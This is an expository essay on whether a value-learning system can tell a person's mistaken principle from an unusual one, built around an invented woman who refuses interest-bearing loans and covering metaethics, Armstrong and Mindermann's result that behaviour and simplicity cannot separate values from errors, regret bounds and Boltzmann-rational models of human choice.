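# Can a value learner tell a mistaken principle from an unusual one?

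## What makes a principle mistaken and what makes it merely unusual

A value learner is a system that works out what a person wants from what they do and say, so that it can act on it. Researchers in artificial intelligence became interested in such systems because hand-written statements of what people want tend to go wrong, and even a small error can lead a machine to do something nobody asked for. But people make mistakes and also differ from one another, and a mistake and a difference can look the same from the outside. They are hardest to tell apart in principles, meaning general rules that a person acts on and would cite as reasons, such as "never borrow at interest". If few people hold a rule and following it costs money, the learner has to work out whether the person who holds it is mistaken or cares about something that others don't.

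Mara, an invented person, turns down every interest-bearing loan. Her old boiler uses about £1,000 more gas a year than a new one would. A new one costs £3,000, which she doesn't have, and a lender offers her the money at 5 per cent over five years. She would repay roughly £3,400 and save about £5,000 on gas in that time, so the loan would leave her about £1,600 better off. She refuses it and keeps the old boiler.

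Mara's refusal has several possible explanations. She may have slipped, by misreading the rate or ticking the wrong box, which is a good explanation for one refusal but a poor one for a lifetime of them. She may have a false belief about what loans cost, and think that the debt will double before she can clear it. Or she may know exactly what the loan would cost and be far more frightened of debt than the risk warrants. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives an everyday case of the same ambiguity. A shopper called Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf, which he would do if he wanted anchovies, but also if he wanted tuna and thought the can held tuna.

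Her rule might also misapply her deeper aims. Suppose she refuses interest because she hates to see lenders exploit the poor, and hasn't noticed that this lender is a credit union owned by her poorer neighbours. Or she may have thought about it for years and concluded that charging interest is wrong, in which case she knowingly accepts the £1,600 cost.

The UK government's page *Alternative student finance* acknowledges that some students in England, like Mara, feel unable to take interest-bearing student loans because of "faith or conscience". Dickinson's *A graduate tax is coming after all for Muslim students* cites a 2021 estimate that over 12,000 Muslim students a year either stay away from university or pay out of pocket. The government is preparing an interest-free scheme for them, and according to Education Hub's *Alternative Student Finance* (2025), the payments will match those of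 the ordinary loan in amount and timing. A student who refuses the loan but would join that scheme can hardly be objecting to the cost, provided she knows that the payments match. The scheme has not opened, so nobody can yet observe students choosing between the two.

*To Borrow or Not to Borrow* (Karlan, Osman and Shammout, 2017) reports an experiment with a microfinance lender in Jordan that was introducing a loan with a bank fee in place of interest, to comply with Islamic law. Staff approached people in markets and residential areas and made each a randomly assigned loan offer. At equal prices, 18.4 per cent of those offered the conventional loan applied, against 22.0 per cent of those offered the fee-based one. Religious people, identified by whether they watched religious television, were half as sensitive to the price of the fee-based loan as other people were. Conscience is the obvious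 explanation, but the paper also discusses others, such as greater trust in a lender that offers a religious product.

Caetano, Palacios and Patrinos (2018) tested debt aversion by presenting people with financially equivalent contracts and varying the description. People were less likely to choose a contract when it was called a loan. Much as in Jordan, people turned away from one of two contracts that cost the same, yet most readers will attribute the Jordanian result to conviction and this one to a quirk. The choices alone don't justify that distinction, but the word "loan" also made the contract seem more expensive, which suggests that a false belief played some part in the reaction.

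### Rarity and error

A principle is unusual if few people hold it, so the same principle can be ordinary in one place or period and odd in another. Mara's rule would strike most British lenders as eccentric, but in Jordan, 32 per cent of respondents to a survey that Karlan and colleagues cite gave religious reasons for not seeking conventional loans. In 1745 Pope Benedict XIV issued an encyclical condemning interest on loans as usury, so a Catholic of that time who shared Mara's rule agreed with the Church's teaching.

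Whether a principle is mistaken is a separate question from whether it is unusual. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, compares moral agreement to agreement that a bomb is safe, which does nothing to make it safe. He adds that people who think carefully and honestly about what to do can still get it wrong. Even philosophers who disagree with Dancy can grant that a majority may rely on false information. A principle can therefore be unusual, mistaken, both or neither, and there are real cases of each.

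| | Not mistaken | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | People should keep their promises. | One person may own another. Whole societies lived by this rule; today nearly everyone judges it wrong. |
| **Rare** | No one may own another, as four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, argued in a petition of 1688. | A person should live without food. Breatharians teach this, and some followers have died trying. |

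Opposition to slavery was unusual in 1688 and is common now, but accepting slavery was mistaken then too. The Germantown petitioners made their case against it to their fellow Quakers, whose yearly meeting declined to rule on it. A value learner that relied on local opinion would have classified the petitioners' principle as mistaken and the slaveholders' as correct.

Whoever fills in the right-hand column of the table judges by present-day standards, and a planter in 1688 would have filled it in differently. A sceptic might object that this makes the table biased. The difference is a reason for modesty about where to put a disputed principle such as Mara's, but it doesn't follow that the planter's entries were as good as ours.

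### Four standards of error

If rarity doesn't make a principle mistaken, something else has to, and there are four candidates.

A principle is most plainly mistaken when it rests on a false factual belief. De Font-Reaulx imagines a person who values smoking because he wrongly believes it hardly affects his health, and who would not smoke otherwise. Mara's rule is mistaken in this way if she holds it because she thinks the debt will double. Student loans offer a more realistic example. Dickinson reports that the government expects only about half of graduates on the current English plan to repay in full; the others will earn too little or reach the 40-year limit first. A student who refuses a loan because she is certain she would repay everything with interest has misjudged her odds. But if she would still refuse after someone corrected her, her principle doesn't depend on the false belief,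 so that error doesn't make it mistaken.

A principle can also fit badly with the person's other values. People value many things for the sake of something else. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to keep his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. A rule that someone values as a means to an end can stop serving that end. The borrower whose question opens Badshah's *Ruling On UK Student Finance Loans In Light Of Riba Prohibition* has this worry about the ban on *riba*, the Arabic term for forbidden interest. The borrower understands the ban as a protection against financial harm and exploitation, and notes that a UK student loan behaves more like a tax, since repayments start only above a certain income and the balance can lapse after 30 years.

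Experts who accept the ban disagree about whether it covers UK student loans. Times Higher Education's *English universities must publicise the fact that student loans are really a tax* suggests that most suitably trained jurists who know the UK system permit the loan. A survey of 205 Muslim scholars, reported by the website Salaam, found an almost equal split, with about a fifth undecided. The survey's figure is safer because it is a count, while the article gives an impression of a narrower group. A believer who obeys the ban as a command, whatever its purpose, may see no misfit.

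Bad fit can also occur across time. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to the philosopher Sharon Street, considers a version in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so he wakes on Tuesday regretting the agonizing operation he happily booked for that day. As Street points out, his earlier and later selves are then in conflict.

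Failure under reflection is a looser standard. Mara's rule fails under reflection if she would give it up after thinking it over carefully. A rule based on an exaggerated fear of debt probably fails this way, because a frightened person can often agree, when calm, that the fear is out of proportion. She may simply stop finding the rule convincing, without discovering a particular false belief or a conflict among her values. But the result depends heavily on what counts as thinking it over well, and philosophers have proposed demanding answers, including full-information theories, which define the test by what she would want if she knew everything relevant.

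The remaining kind of mistake is moral falsity. A principle may be wrong as a claim about right and wrong even though its holder has the facts straight and has no second thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) discusses a perfectly coherent Caligula, whose aim is to make people suffer as much as possible. He would use any new fact to do more harm, so if he is mistaken, it is only by the moral standard.

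The slip with the tick-box fails none of the four, because in that case Mara's principles had nothing to do with her refusal.

### What realists, subjectivists and constructivists accept

Whether moral claims can be false is a question for metaethics, which asks what moral claims are and what could make them true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them succeed. A realist can use all four standards. If Mara says that charging interest is wrong and her lender says it isn't, the realist thinks they contradict each other, so one of them has said something false. Some realists add that in most moral disputes, people share principles but disagree about ordinary facts. If these realists are right, checking those facts would catch most moral errors too. Other realists think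 that some disagreements are about the basic principles themselves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses "subjectivism" for the view that a moral judgment reports the speaker's own attitude, so "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing". It is one of several views on which moral facts exist but depend on us, as a diamond's price does. For a subjectivist, Mara's conviction is true as long as she really disapproves of interest. She could be wrong only by misreading herself, for instance by mistaking fear for disapproval, though her reasons can still rest on false beliefs or fit badly with her other aims. Whether reflection could show that she is mistaken depends on whether the subjectivist counts only her current attitudes or also those she would come to have.

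Constructivists think that normative truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. For them moral falsity and failure under reflection come to much the same thing, since a false principle is one that would not survive the right procedure. They quarrel about the procedure. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard hold that proper reflection leads every rational agent to the same moral principles, so Caligula must have reasoned badly somewhere. Humeans such as Street start from whatever the agent happens to value, and they accept that a coherent Caligula would have reasons to torture people. (Error theorists, who hold that no moral claim is true, get no help from the moral standard: it would condemn Mara's principle and her lender's alike.)

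What a value learner needs to find out depends on which of these positions is right. For a realist, whether Mara's conviction is true depends on facts about interest, and watching Mara can reveal only what she believes about it. For a subjectivist, it depends on her own attitude. For a Humean constructivist, it depends on what her values commit her to, which she may not have worked out herself, and for a Kantian, it depends on what any rational agent would be committed to.

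There may also be no definite answer to find. *Learning values, or defining them?* contrasts whether a teapot is drifting between the orbits of Earth and Mars, which has an answer though nobody has looked, with whether Argentina properly beat England in the 1986 World Cup after Maradona scored with his hand, which depends on what one means by winning. The essay argues that most procedures for learning human values are closer to the football case, because they define a person's values while appearing to discover them. This seems right about reflection, where somebody has to choose the conditions, but it is too strong for the factual standard. Whether Mara's debt would double has an answer that doesn't depend on a definition, and it is much easier to check than the teapot.

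### What a value learner observes

A system that only imitated Mara would not need to make this distinction. It would refuse loans because she does. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the larger aim of learning what people care about from their behaviour, well enough that a machine could pursue it more capably than they do. Such a machine has to work out which refusals to copy and which to correct.

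The learner's evidence comes mainly from four sources: Mara's choices, such as declining the boiler loan; demonstrations, such as how she handles a month's bills; comparisons, such as which of two repayment plans she prefers; and her statements. People do not always give their real reasons, so even a direct statement that interest is wrong may not reveal her principle. In *Increasing Financial Inclusion in the Muslim World*, Karlan, Osman and Shammout (2021) compared the reasons that different groups in the Jordanian experiment gave for refusing, and estimated that surveys overstate the importance of religious objections by a third. Their earlier paper suggests that some people who object to the price may find religion a more acceptable reason to give.

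Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define terms for what the learner must infer. A *reward function*, R, represents what a person values by assigning a number, between −1 and 1 in their set-up, to each action in each situation. A *policy*, π, specifies what the person would do in every situation. The *planner*, p, is the process that turns the reward function into the policy, including the person's biases and lapses, so that p(R) = π. At best the learner knows π, and from it must infer a *decomposition*, a pair of planner and reward function that together produce that policy.

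At least two combinations of reward function and planner could explain Mara's policy. Her reward function might give −1 to signing for interest and her planner might be faultless, so that refusing gets her what she wants. Or her reward function might count only money, and panic in her planner might stop her from signing. She behaves the same way in both cases, but a system that attributes her refusal to conviction leaves the boiler alone, while one that attributes it to panic takes out the loan for her.

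A bare list of numbers also leaves out why Mara values what she does. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who values a flu vaccination because she values not having flu. A utility function, which ranks outcomes by number much as R does, can represent that Miriam values both, but not that she values the first because of the second. A learner would have to examine Mara's reasons for her rule to find a false belief behind it or a deeper aim that it no longer serves.

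Something is *identifiable* if enough data of the relevant kind could settle it. Some failures of identifiability are harmless. For example, halving every number in R leaves Mara's preferences unchanged. Others disappear once the learner has watched a perfectly rational person in enough different situations. Armstrong and Mindermann add a kind that arises from irrationality and prove that it can remain even when the learner knows the entire policy. Suppose someone offers Mara a fee-based loan at the same price, as the lender did in Jordan, and she takes it. Her choice makes a general fear of debt look less likely. But a planner can contain any pattern of error, including panic triggered only by the word "interest". Caetano and colleagues found that people did recoil from a word.

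## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

The definition of a planner doesn't limit how strange it can be, and Armstrong and Mindermann rely on this. They show that every reward function is compatible with a person's policy π, even when the learner knows all of π and so can predict whatever the person will do. Their one-line proof takes any π and any R and lets p be the planner that maps every reward function to π, so that p(R) = π.

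Such a planner describes someone who would behave the same way whatever she wanted. Nobody would accept that as an account of a person, but the learner has no evidence against it, because it predicts her behaviour perfectly. Observing her does little to narrow down the planner, since any planner that can produce π will produce it from some reward function.

Suppose Mara faces a single situation, the offer of the boiler loan, and can either sign or refuse. She refuses, and at least three explanations are consistent with her refusal.

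| Account of Mara | Reward for signing | Reward for refusing | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational objector to interest | −1 | +1 | Takes the action with the higher reward | Refuses |
| Money-saver who always errs | +1 | −1 | Takes the action with the lower reward | Refuses |
| Creature of habit with no preferences | 0 | 0 | Refuses, whatever the rewards | Refuses |

A helpful system would respect the objector's refusal and correct the money-saver's. It could do either for the creature of habit, since the choice doesn't matter to her.

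All three accounts can also be extended to fit a later choice, such as accepting a fee-based loan. The objector had nothing against fees, the woman who always errs wanted to turn the loan down, and the creature of habit accepted it out of another habit. The accounts may get odder with each addition, but none ever yields a false prediction.

Armstrong and Mindermann see here an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise. They also put it in terms of probability. A learner that weighs hypotheses has to know how likely Mara's behaviour would be if she had a given reward function, and that depends on her planner:

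P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

P(p) is the probability of each planner before any behaviour is observed. The sum can't be computed without it, and Mara's behaviour can't determine it.

Researchers have long known of a milder ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring rewards from behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even a learner that knows the planner can recover the reward function only up to a term that depends on the situation. This ambiguity is milder because the remaining reward functions all make the same behaviour best in the environment where the learner observed it, whereas the objector's and the money-saver's reward functions make opposite behaviours best.

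Asking people to compare options doesn't help much either, although developers train many language models on people's choices between two answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of such a choice as a default tendency to pick one side, plus the difference in value between the options multiplied by the attention the person gives to that difference. Suppose Mara picks the shorter of two repayment plans 55 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of about 0.2. She may see the plans clearly and slightly prefer the shorter one (1 × 0.2), or she may strongly prefer it but hardly notice the terms that matter to her (0.1 × 2). She may also have no preference and a default of 0.2 towards whichever plan comes first on the page.

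Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate these ingredients in general, however many the learner collects. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a person with a fixed bias, whose actions can match those of an unbiased person in a different environment. Other kinds of data can help. In one set of perceptual comparisons that Xing examined, people's response times carried information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not.

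### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose a machine has to decide about the loan on Mara's behalf, and knows only that she is either the objector or the money-saver. *Regret* measures how much value she loses compared with the best decision for her true reward function. If the machine signs and she is the objector, she gets −1 instead of +1, a regret of 2. If it refuses and she is the money-saver, the regret is also 2. Signing with probability q gives an expected regret of 2q if she is the objector and 2(1 − q) if she is the money-saver. These add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1. Tossing a coin achieves this minimum.

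In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved the general version of this for machines whose reward signal may be faulty. They paired each possible reward function with its reverse, so that whatever a policy gains under one it loses under the other. A policy's regrets under the two functions add up to the gap between the best and worst results that any policy could get. For the pair with the largest gap, that gap equals the worst possible regret, so every policy has at least half that regret under one of the two functions.

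In one illustration, a household robot stands in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor and makes it register the maximum reward. The robot might distrust this reading and bake cakes instead. But for all it knows, the reading for cakes is the corrupt one and standing in the shower really does deserve the maximum reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to people by treating their actual behaviour as a corrupted version of their ideal behaviour. This was a small step, and in a report published with the paper, a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the theorem and recommended giving it less emphasis.

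Even the most cautious machine can't rule out half the maximum loss. A machine that commits to one account of Mara may incur all of it if that account is wrong. Still, this is a worst case over every possible reward function, including some on which Mara wants to freeze. A learner that gave such reward functions a very low probability would expect to lose far less. It would need a principled way to assign those probabilities, and the obvious candidate is a preference for simple explanations.

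### Why simplicity does not pick out the right account

Infinitely many theories also fit any finite set of scientific measurements, and scientists usually favour the simple ones, a preference known as Occam's razor. To make simplicity exact, Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They spend most of their paper arguing that the shortest account of Mara's behaviour is not the sensible one, which puts her real values in R and her real failings in p.

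They begin with a lower limit. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit Mara can get her policy by applying one to the other, which takes a very short instruction. So no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy itself:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the length of a few lines of code. They then build three decompositions out of the policy, adding only a few lines each time. These are the *degenerate decompositions*, and the three rows of Mara's table are miniature versions of them:

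- The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner carries out π regardless.
- The reward function gives 1 to whatever π does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward function gives −1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these accounts is at most a few lines longer than K(π), so each is about as short as an account of Mara can be. A learner that looked for the shortest account could easily choose one of them.

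The rational objector looked like the most reasonable of the three in the table because the table covers only one decision. Applied to a whole life, her account implies that people always do exactly what they want. On her account, Ben, who picked up anchovies thinking they were tuna, wanted anchovies, and if Mara ticks the wrong box, she wanted to tick that box. In a talk about the result, Armstrong says that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to treat every decision of our lives as the best we could have made. A participant in the discussion of *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* gives the example of an alien that could see all the chances of profit around us but had no good model of human irrationality. It would conclude that we don't want to be rich.

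A learner might exclude these three by hand, but there is another construction that starts from the sensible decomposition itself. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward function what p would do with its reverse, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

and the reversed pair produces exactly the same behaviour. Suppose the learner has found an excellent account of Mara, in which she loves her children, hates the cold and objects to interest, with an accurate list of her lapses. There is an account of about the same length on which she dislikes her children, loves the cold, longs to pay interest, and goes wrong in a way that hides all of it. Simplicity gives no reason to choose between them.

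These results depend on the programming language. In a language designed so that the symbol 0 stands for the sensible account, that account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, which can express operations like "take the highest" and "reverse the sign" briefly. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The restriction seems fair, since a programmer would already have to know which account is sensible to design a language that favours it.

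Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If the measure penalises long running times as well as long programs, the account on which Mara wants nothing does as well as before, because its planner never uses the rewards. The other two accounts also remain competitive if the planner may read the program that computes the rewards. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the account on which Mara wants nothing, and limiting the complexity of the planner favours the one on which she never makes a mistake.

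To show that a preference for simplicity would mislead the learner, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible account to be much longer than the degenerate ones. They conjecture this but have not proved it. One of their reasons is that a sensible account must describe people's errors in enormous detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of that effect for each person and each kind of purchase, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

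The paper also argues that a person's behaviour leaves open much of what counts as an error. In a study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a decomposition of Mara would also contain information about whoever made it. The paper adds that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe and haven't found one.

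### Whether the argument would also defeat physics

Critics have objected that this argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, with laws L and initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This explanation also has degenerate versions, in which the initial conditions are an empty void and the only law is "then E happens", or the initial conditions are E itself and the laws do nothing. Anyone who has the true laws can build either version from them with a few extra lines. The true laws are complicated, and physicists still haven't fully found them after centuries of searching. If those facts showed that Occam's razor fails for Mara, they would also show that it fails for physics, where most people trust it.

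The critics argue that the conjecture compares the wrong things. However long the sensible account of Mara is, the question is whether anything shorter would generate her behaviour, and perhaps nothing would. People may behave as they do because they have wants and imperfect ways of pursuing them. If so, the shortest program for π would contain the sensible p and R. The degenerate decompositions all contain a program for π, so they would be slightly longer than the sensible one, and a strict preference for the shortest would reject them.

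One reply is that physicists are trying to predict what happens, which for Mara corresponds to finding π, and the learner already has π. Splitting π into values and errors is a further task. This reply is only half convincing, because physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, and for that they need the split between laws and initial conditions. A better reply is that a sensible decomposition contains more information about error. It lets us work out how far Mara falls short of her own aims in every situation, while the degenerate ones give only trivial answers, such as that she never falls short. The sensible decomposition must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both her behaviour and the intricate record of her failings. Unless her failings can be computed simply from her behaviour, it is longer than the degenerate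 ones.

Critics answer that this assumes its conclusion. They say nobody has ruled out a simple method, though they don't claim that one exists. The conjecture remains unproven, and the failure to find a simple method is only weak evidence that none exists, just as the failure to find simple laws of motion by 1600 was weak evidence that there were none.

Another commentator has suggested that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the right decomposition were the shortest, because many others are nearly the same length. In physics the shortest decomposition may be the right one, because the world plausibly does run on laws that stay the same whatever the starting conditions. But it is very unlikely that a single reward function drives everything a person does. The shortest program for Mara's behaviour might have a dozen parts, none of them labelled as a value or an error, and people would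 have to argue about which parts a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

The sign-flipped account survives the objection from physics too. A planner that looks for the lowest number takes no more code than one that looks for the highest, and a list of rewards is the same length with its signs reversed. Critics therefore can't rule the account out with a strict preference for shorter theories by claiming that a reversal always adds length. In physics such a reversal is harmless. Physicists could swap the labels "positive" and "negative" on all electric charges without changing any prediction. Swapping the signs on Mara's values wouldn't change any predictions either, but a machine that acted on the reversed values would set about ruining her life.

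Simplicity can help us judge people. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, gives only where others can see, and gives to charities that achieve nothing. We could defend his sincerity with a separate excuse for each fact, but "he wants people to think he cares" explains them all more briefly, and most of us would believe it. Simplicity helps less with Mara. If we describe her as sensible about everything except loans at interest, we need one extra clause about interest. We can put that clause in her reward function, as an objection, or in her planner, as a panic, and it is about as long in either place.

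### Looking inside the algorithm

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show what a learner could gain by seeing how a person reaches her decisions as well as what she does. Alice is playing Bob and must call or fold, and either choice ends the hand. The shared cards are the seven of hearts, the ten of clubs, the ten of spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds the kings of clubs and hearts, which give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence.

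Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want money and, having considered the cards, expect to win. Or she may want Bob, think that winning a big pot would put him in a good mood, and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand, but calling makes sense under both.

Now suppose Alice is a program and we can read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. Both versions produce the same output, but the code makes the motive obvious in each case.

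But it is obvious only because the programmer gave the variables helpful names. The reader has to assume that the variable labelled as the chance of winning really stands for that. Philosophers call the question of how symbols inside a system come to be about things outside it the problem of symbol grounding. Brains don't come with labels, but *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans could help, because they show to some extent how the brain handles particular concepts and images. If researchers could find the part of Mara's brain that represents the cost of a loan, and see that its estimate jumps wildly at the word "interest", they would have good evidence of a false belief. But they would first have to know that this part represents the cost, and they would have learned that from people whose beliefs they thought they could already read.

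An easier way to resolve the example is to watch Alice play more hands, including some where she knows what Bob holds. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, which follows up the example, concedes that the doubt about her doesn't really persist. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that we could tell in practice, but only because we would bring many assumptions about people to the other hands. The theorem does not rule out that somebody who seemed to want money in every hand was trying, and failing, to seduce everyone at the table.

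### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People constantly judge one another's motives, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, they must be relying on something besides behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these extra premises *normative assumptions*. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) defines them as assumptions about an agent's preferences, beliefs or biases that one can't fully deduce from observation. One example is "Nobody wants to be in agony for its own sake", which alone would rule out many sign-flipped accounts.

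*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* traces our agreement about what people want to a shared capacity for empathy, which evolved along with our goals and our sense of how people act on them. We work out what someone wants by modelling her as a creature like ourselves. The essay maintains that her preferences are an interpretation we choose to take, though they seem to be plain facts about her because we interpret her so easily. A superintelligent machine could predict people perfectly and conclude, without being wrong, that they are always rational.

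A reader called Veedrac, whose comments the essay answers, replies with an analogy to temperature. A scale can use bigger numbers for hotter things or for colder things, and neither choice is more correct, but some things are still objectively hotter than others. Similarly, there may be many mathematical models of Mara and still be a fact about what she likes.

Veedrac seems right that, despite the theorem, there is a fact about whether Ben thought the can held tuna, even if the way he picked it up doesn't reveal it. But the thermometer analogy also shows why the learner needs an assumption. Someone who finds a thermometer with an unlabelled scale can hold it over a flame to see which direction means hotter, because they already know that flames are hot. The learner likewise needs a case in which it already knows what somebody wants.

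Economists who infer preferences from behaviour face the same problem and often deal with it by making an assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such assumption, rational expectations, as strong. It holds that people's beliefs about what will happen match the real probabilities. In Mara's case, this rules out the possibility that she thinks her debt will double. Conviction then looks more likely, but only because the economist has assumed that one kind of mistake is impossible.

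A value learner can also assume that people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone whose average loss per decision shrinks towards zero with experience. An observer can do well by copying her latest choice, but can't work out how much she prefers it to the others. On this assumption, Mara's decades of refusing loans suggest that refusing is best for her. But if she refuses out of panic, the panic may never wear off, in which case the assumption is false of her.

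Other researchers write down explicit models of human bias. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a system would need few normative assumptions, and people could get it started by labelling some examples. For example, they could label paying more for chocolate because of one's social security number as an error, and paying more because the chocolate tastes better as a preference. Mara's refusal is much harder to label. A banker might call it an error and a believer might call it a preference, and the system would learn whichever assumption its labellers held.

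### The easy goal inference problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano found a similar difficulty without using a theorem about simplicity. He imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the *easy* goal inference problem because it removes every practical difficulty, and he considers it wide open.

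Christiano thinks more data and better prediction don't help, because even a perfect model of Mara's behaviour would only let a machine imitate her. To do better than she does, the machine needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so he calls the model of error "the main affair". He doubts that this model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, doesn't distinguish the good part of a decision from the bad part.

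He allows that the problem is manageable in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where it is nearly right to treat a person as rational with a little noise added. He doesn't expect this to work for designing a city or running a company. Mara's loan resembles both kinds of task. The arithmetic of gas and repayments is narrow enough for a simple model, but her refusal is plainly an error on that model because it leaves out everything she might care about besides money.

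Christiano's version of the problem is in one way more troubling than the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem shows that a learner without assumptions will fail, but a few good assumptions might still be enough. Christiano allows any assumptions and finds that nobody knows which to make. He also thinks that researchers with a mature science of the mind may well conclude that the question of what a person wants isn't well defined. If they asked instead what the human brain is optimizing, the most likely principled answer would be something like reproductive success, which few people would accept as a statement of what they want.

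### Perfectly rational people who are wrong about their values

Even a learner that knew the planner exactly would not always know whether a principle was mistaken. Suppose that Alice and Bob are no longer playing poker and that both are perfectly rational, so they make no planning errors. An argument from an online discussion of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows how the learner can still go wrong.

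Alice is unsure of her own values. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she ought to object to interest, which would make signing a loan worth −1 to her and refusing it +1, and a 30 per cent chance that only the money matters, which would reverse those numbers. Signing has an expected value of 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (+1) = −0.4, and refusing has +0.4, so she refuses. Bob is certain that he cares about both avoiding interest and money, in a fixed ratio of 70 to 30. Signing is therefore worth −0.4 to him and refusing +0.4, so he refuses too. He and Alice will keep making the same choices as long as neither learns anything new.

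Suppose a system discovers that only the money matters by Alice's true values. Then her principle of refusing interest was a mistake, even though she reasoned perfectly from what she knew, and the loan would be worth +1 to her. The discovery does not affect Bob, because his principle was never a guess. To help them both, the system would have to treat them differently, but it could not learn this from their behaviour so far.

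A good objection to this is that Alice has a reason to find out more about her values, by reading moral philosophy or talking to people she trusts, and Bob has none. A learner that watched for this could often tell them apart. If it knew what each of them would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann suppose, it would know that Alice changes her mind on hearing the right argument and Bob doesn't. In the original argument, Alice is stipulated to be unable to get more information at present, so the objection doesn't apply. Real people may seldom be so limited, but the argument requires only one question about Alice's values that she has no way to pursue or that nobody around her can answer.

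So Alice's case is less hopeless than the one the theorem describes, because further evidence could resolve it. The system could give her the argument and see what she does, which would settle the matter if she were perfectly rational. But if Mara heard the same argument and signed for the loan the next morning, the system would still have to determine whether she had learned something about her values or had merely given in to a persuasive speaker. It would need information about her planner to do that.

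## Inferring values by assuming how people err

Engineers who build value learners get past the no-free-lunch theorem by choosing one planner, or a small family of planners, before they look at any behaviour. They then search for the reward function that would make such a planner do what the person did. The reward function they infer is only as good as the match between the planner's errors and the person's.

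### Boltzmann rationality

The usual choice is a planner that tends to pick better options but sometimes slips, and slips less often when more is at stake. Researchers call this *Boltzmann rationality*, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of molecules has the same form. The probability that a person takes action a is proportional to an exponential:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

The value includes both what she gets immediately and what she can expect later, and β measures how reliably she acts on it. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option.

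The objector gets +1 for refusing the boiler loan and −1 for signing, and the money-saver gets the reverse. With β = 1, the objector refuses about 88 per cent of the time and the money-saver about 12 per cent, so one refusal favours the objector by about 7.4 to 1. Ten refusals favour her by nearly 500 million to 1. A lower β slows this down but doesn't stop it. At β = 0.1, reaching the same odds takes a hundred refusals. The formula rules out the woman who always does the opposite of what she wants, because it assumes that nobody takes a worse option more often than a better one.

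The formula also leads the learner to infer a stronger objection when a person refuses more consistently. Suppose the learner knows that signing would gain Mara £1,600 and is estimating how much she minds paying interest, with value measured in thousands of pounds and β set to 1. If she refuses 99 out of 100 such loans, the odds of refusal are 99 to 1, so refusing must be worth ln 99 ≈ 4.6 more to her than signing. Since signing would gain her 1.6, her objection must be worth about 4.6 + 1.6 = 6.2, or £6,200 a loan. If she refuses all 100, the best-fitting figure is infinite.

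The arithmetic is the same if Mara panics at the word "interest". The formula treats errors as random, so it makes the same error a hundred times in a row very unlikely. Rohin Shah, who worked on this problem at Berkeley, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a Boltzmann model can explain a systematic mistake only as chance, like a coin that comes up tails every time. He expects such a model to infer instead that people wanted the bad option.

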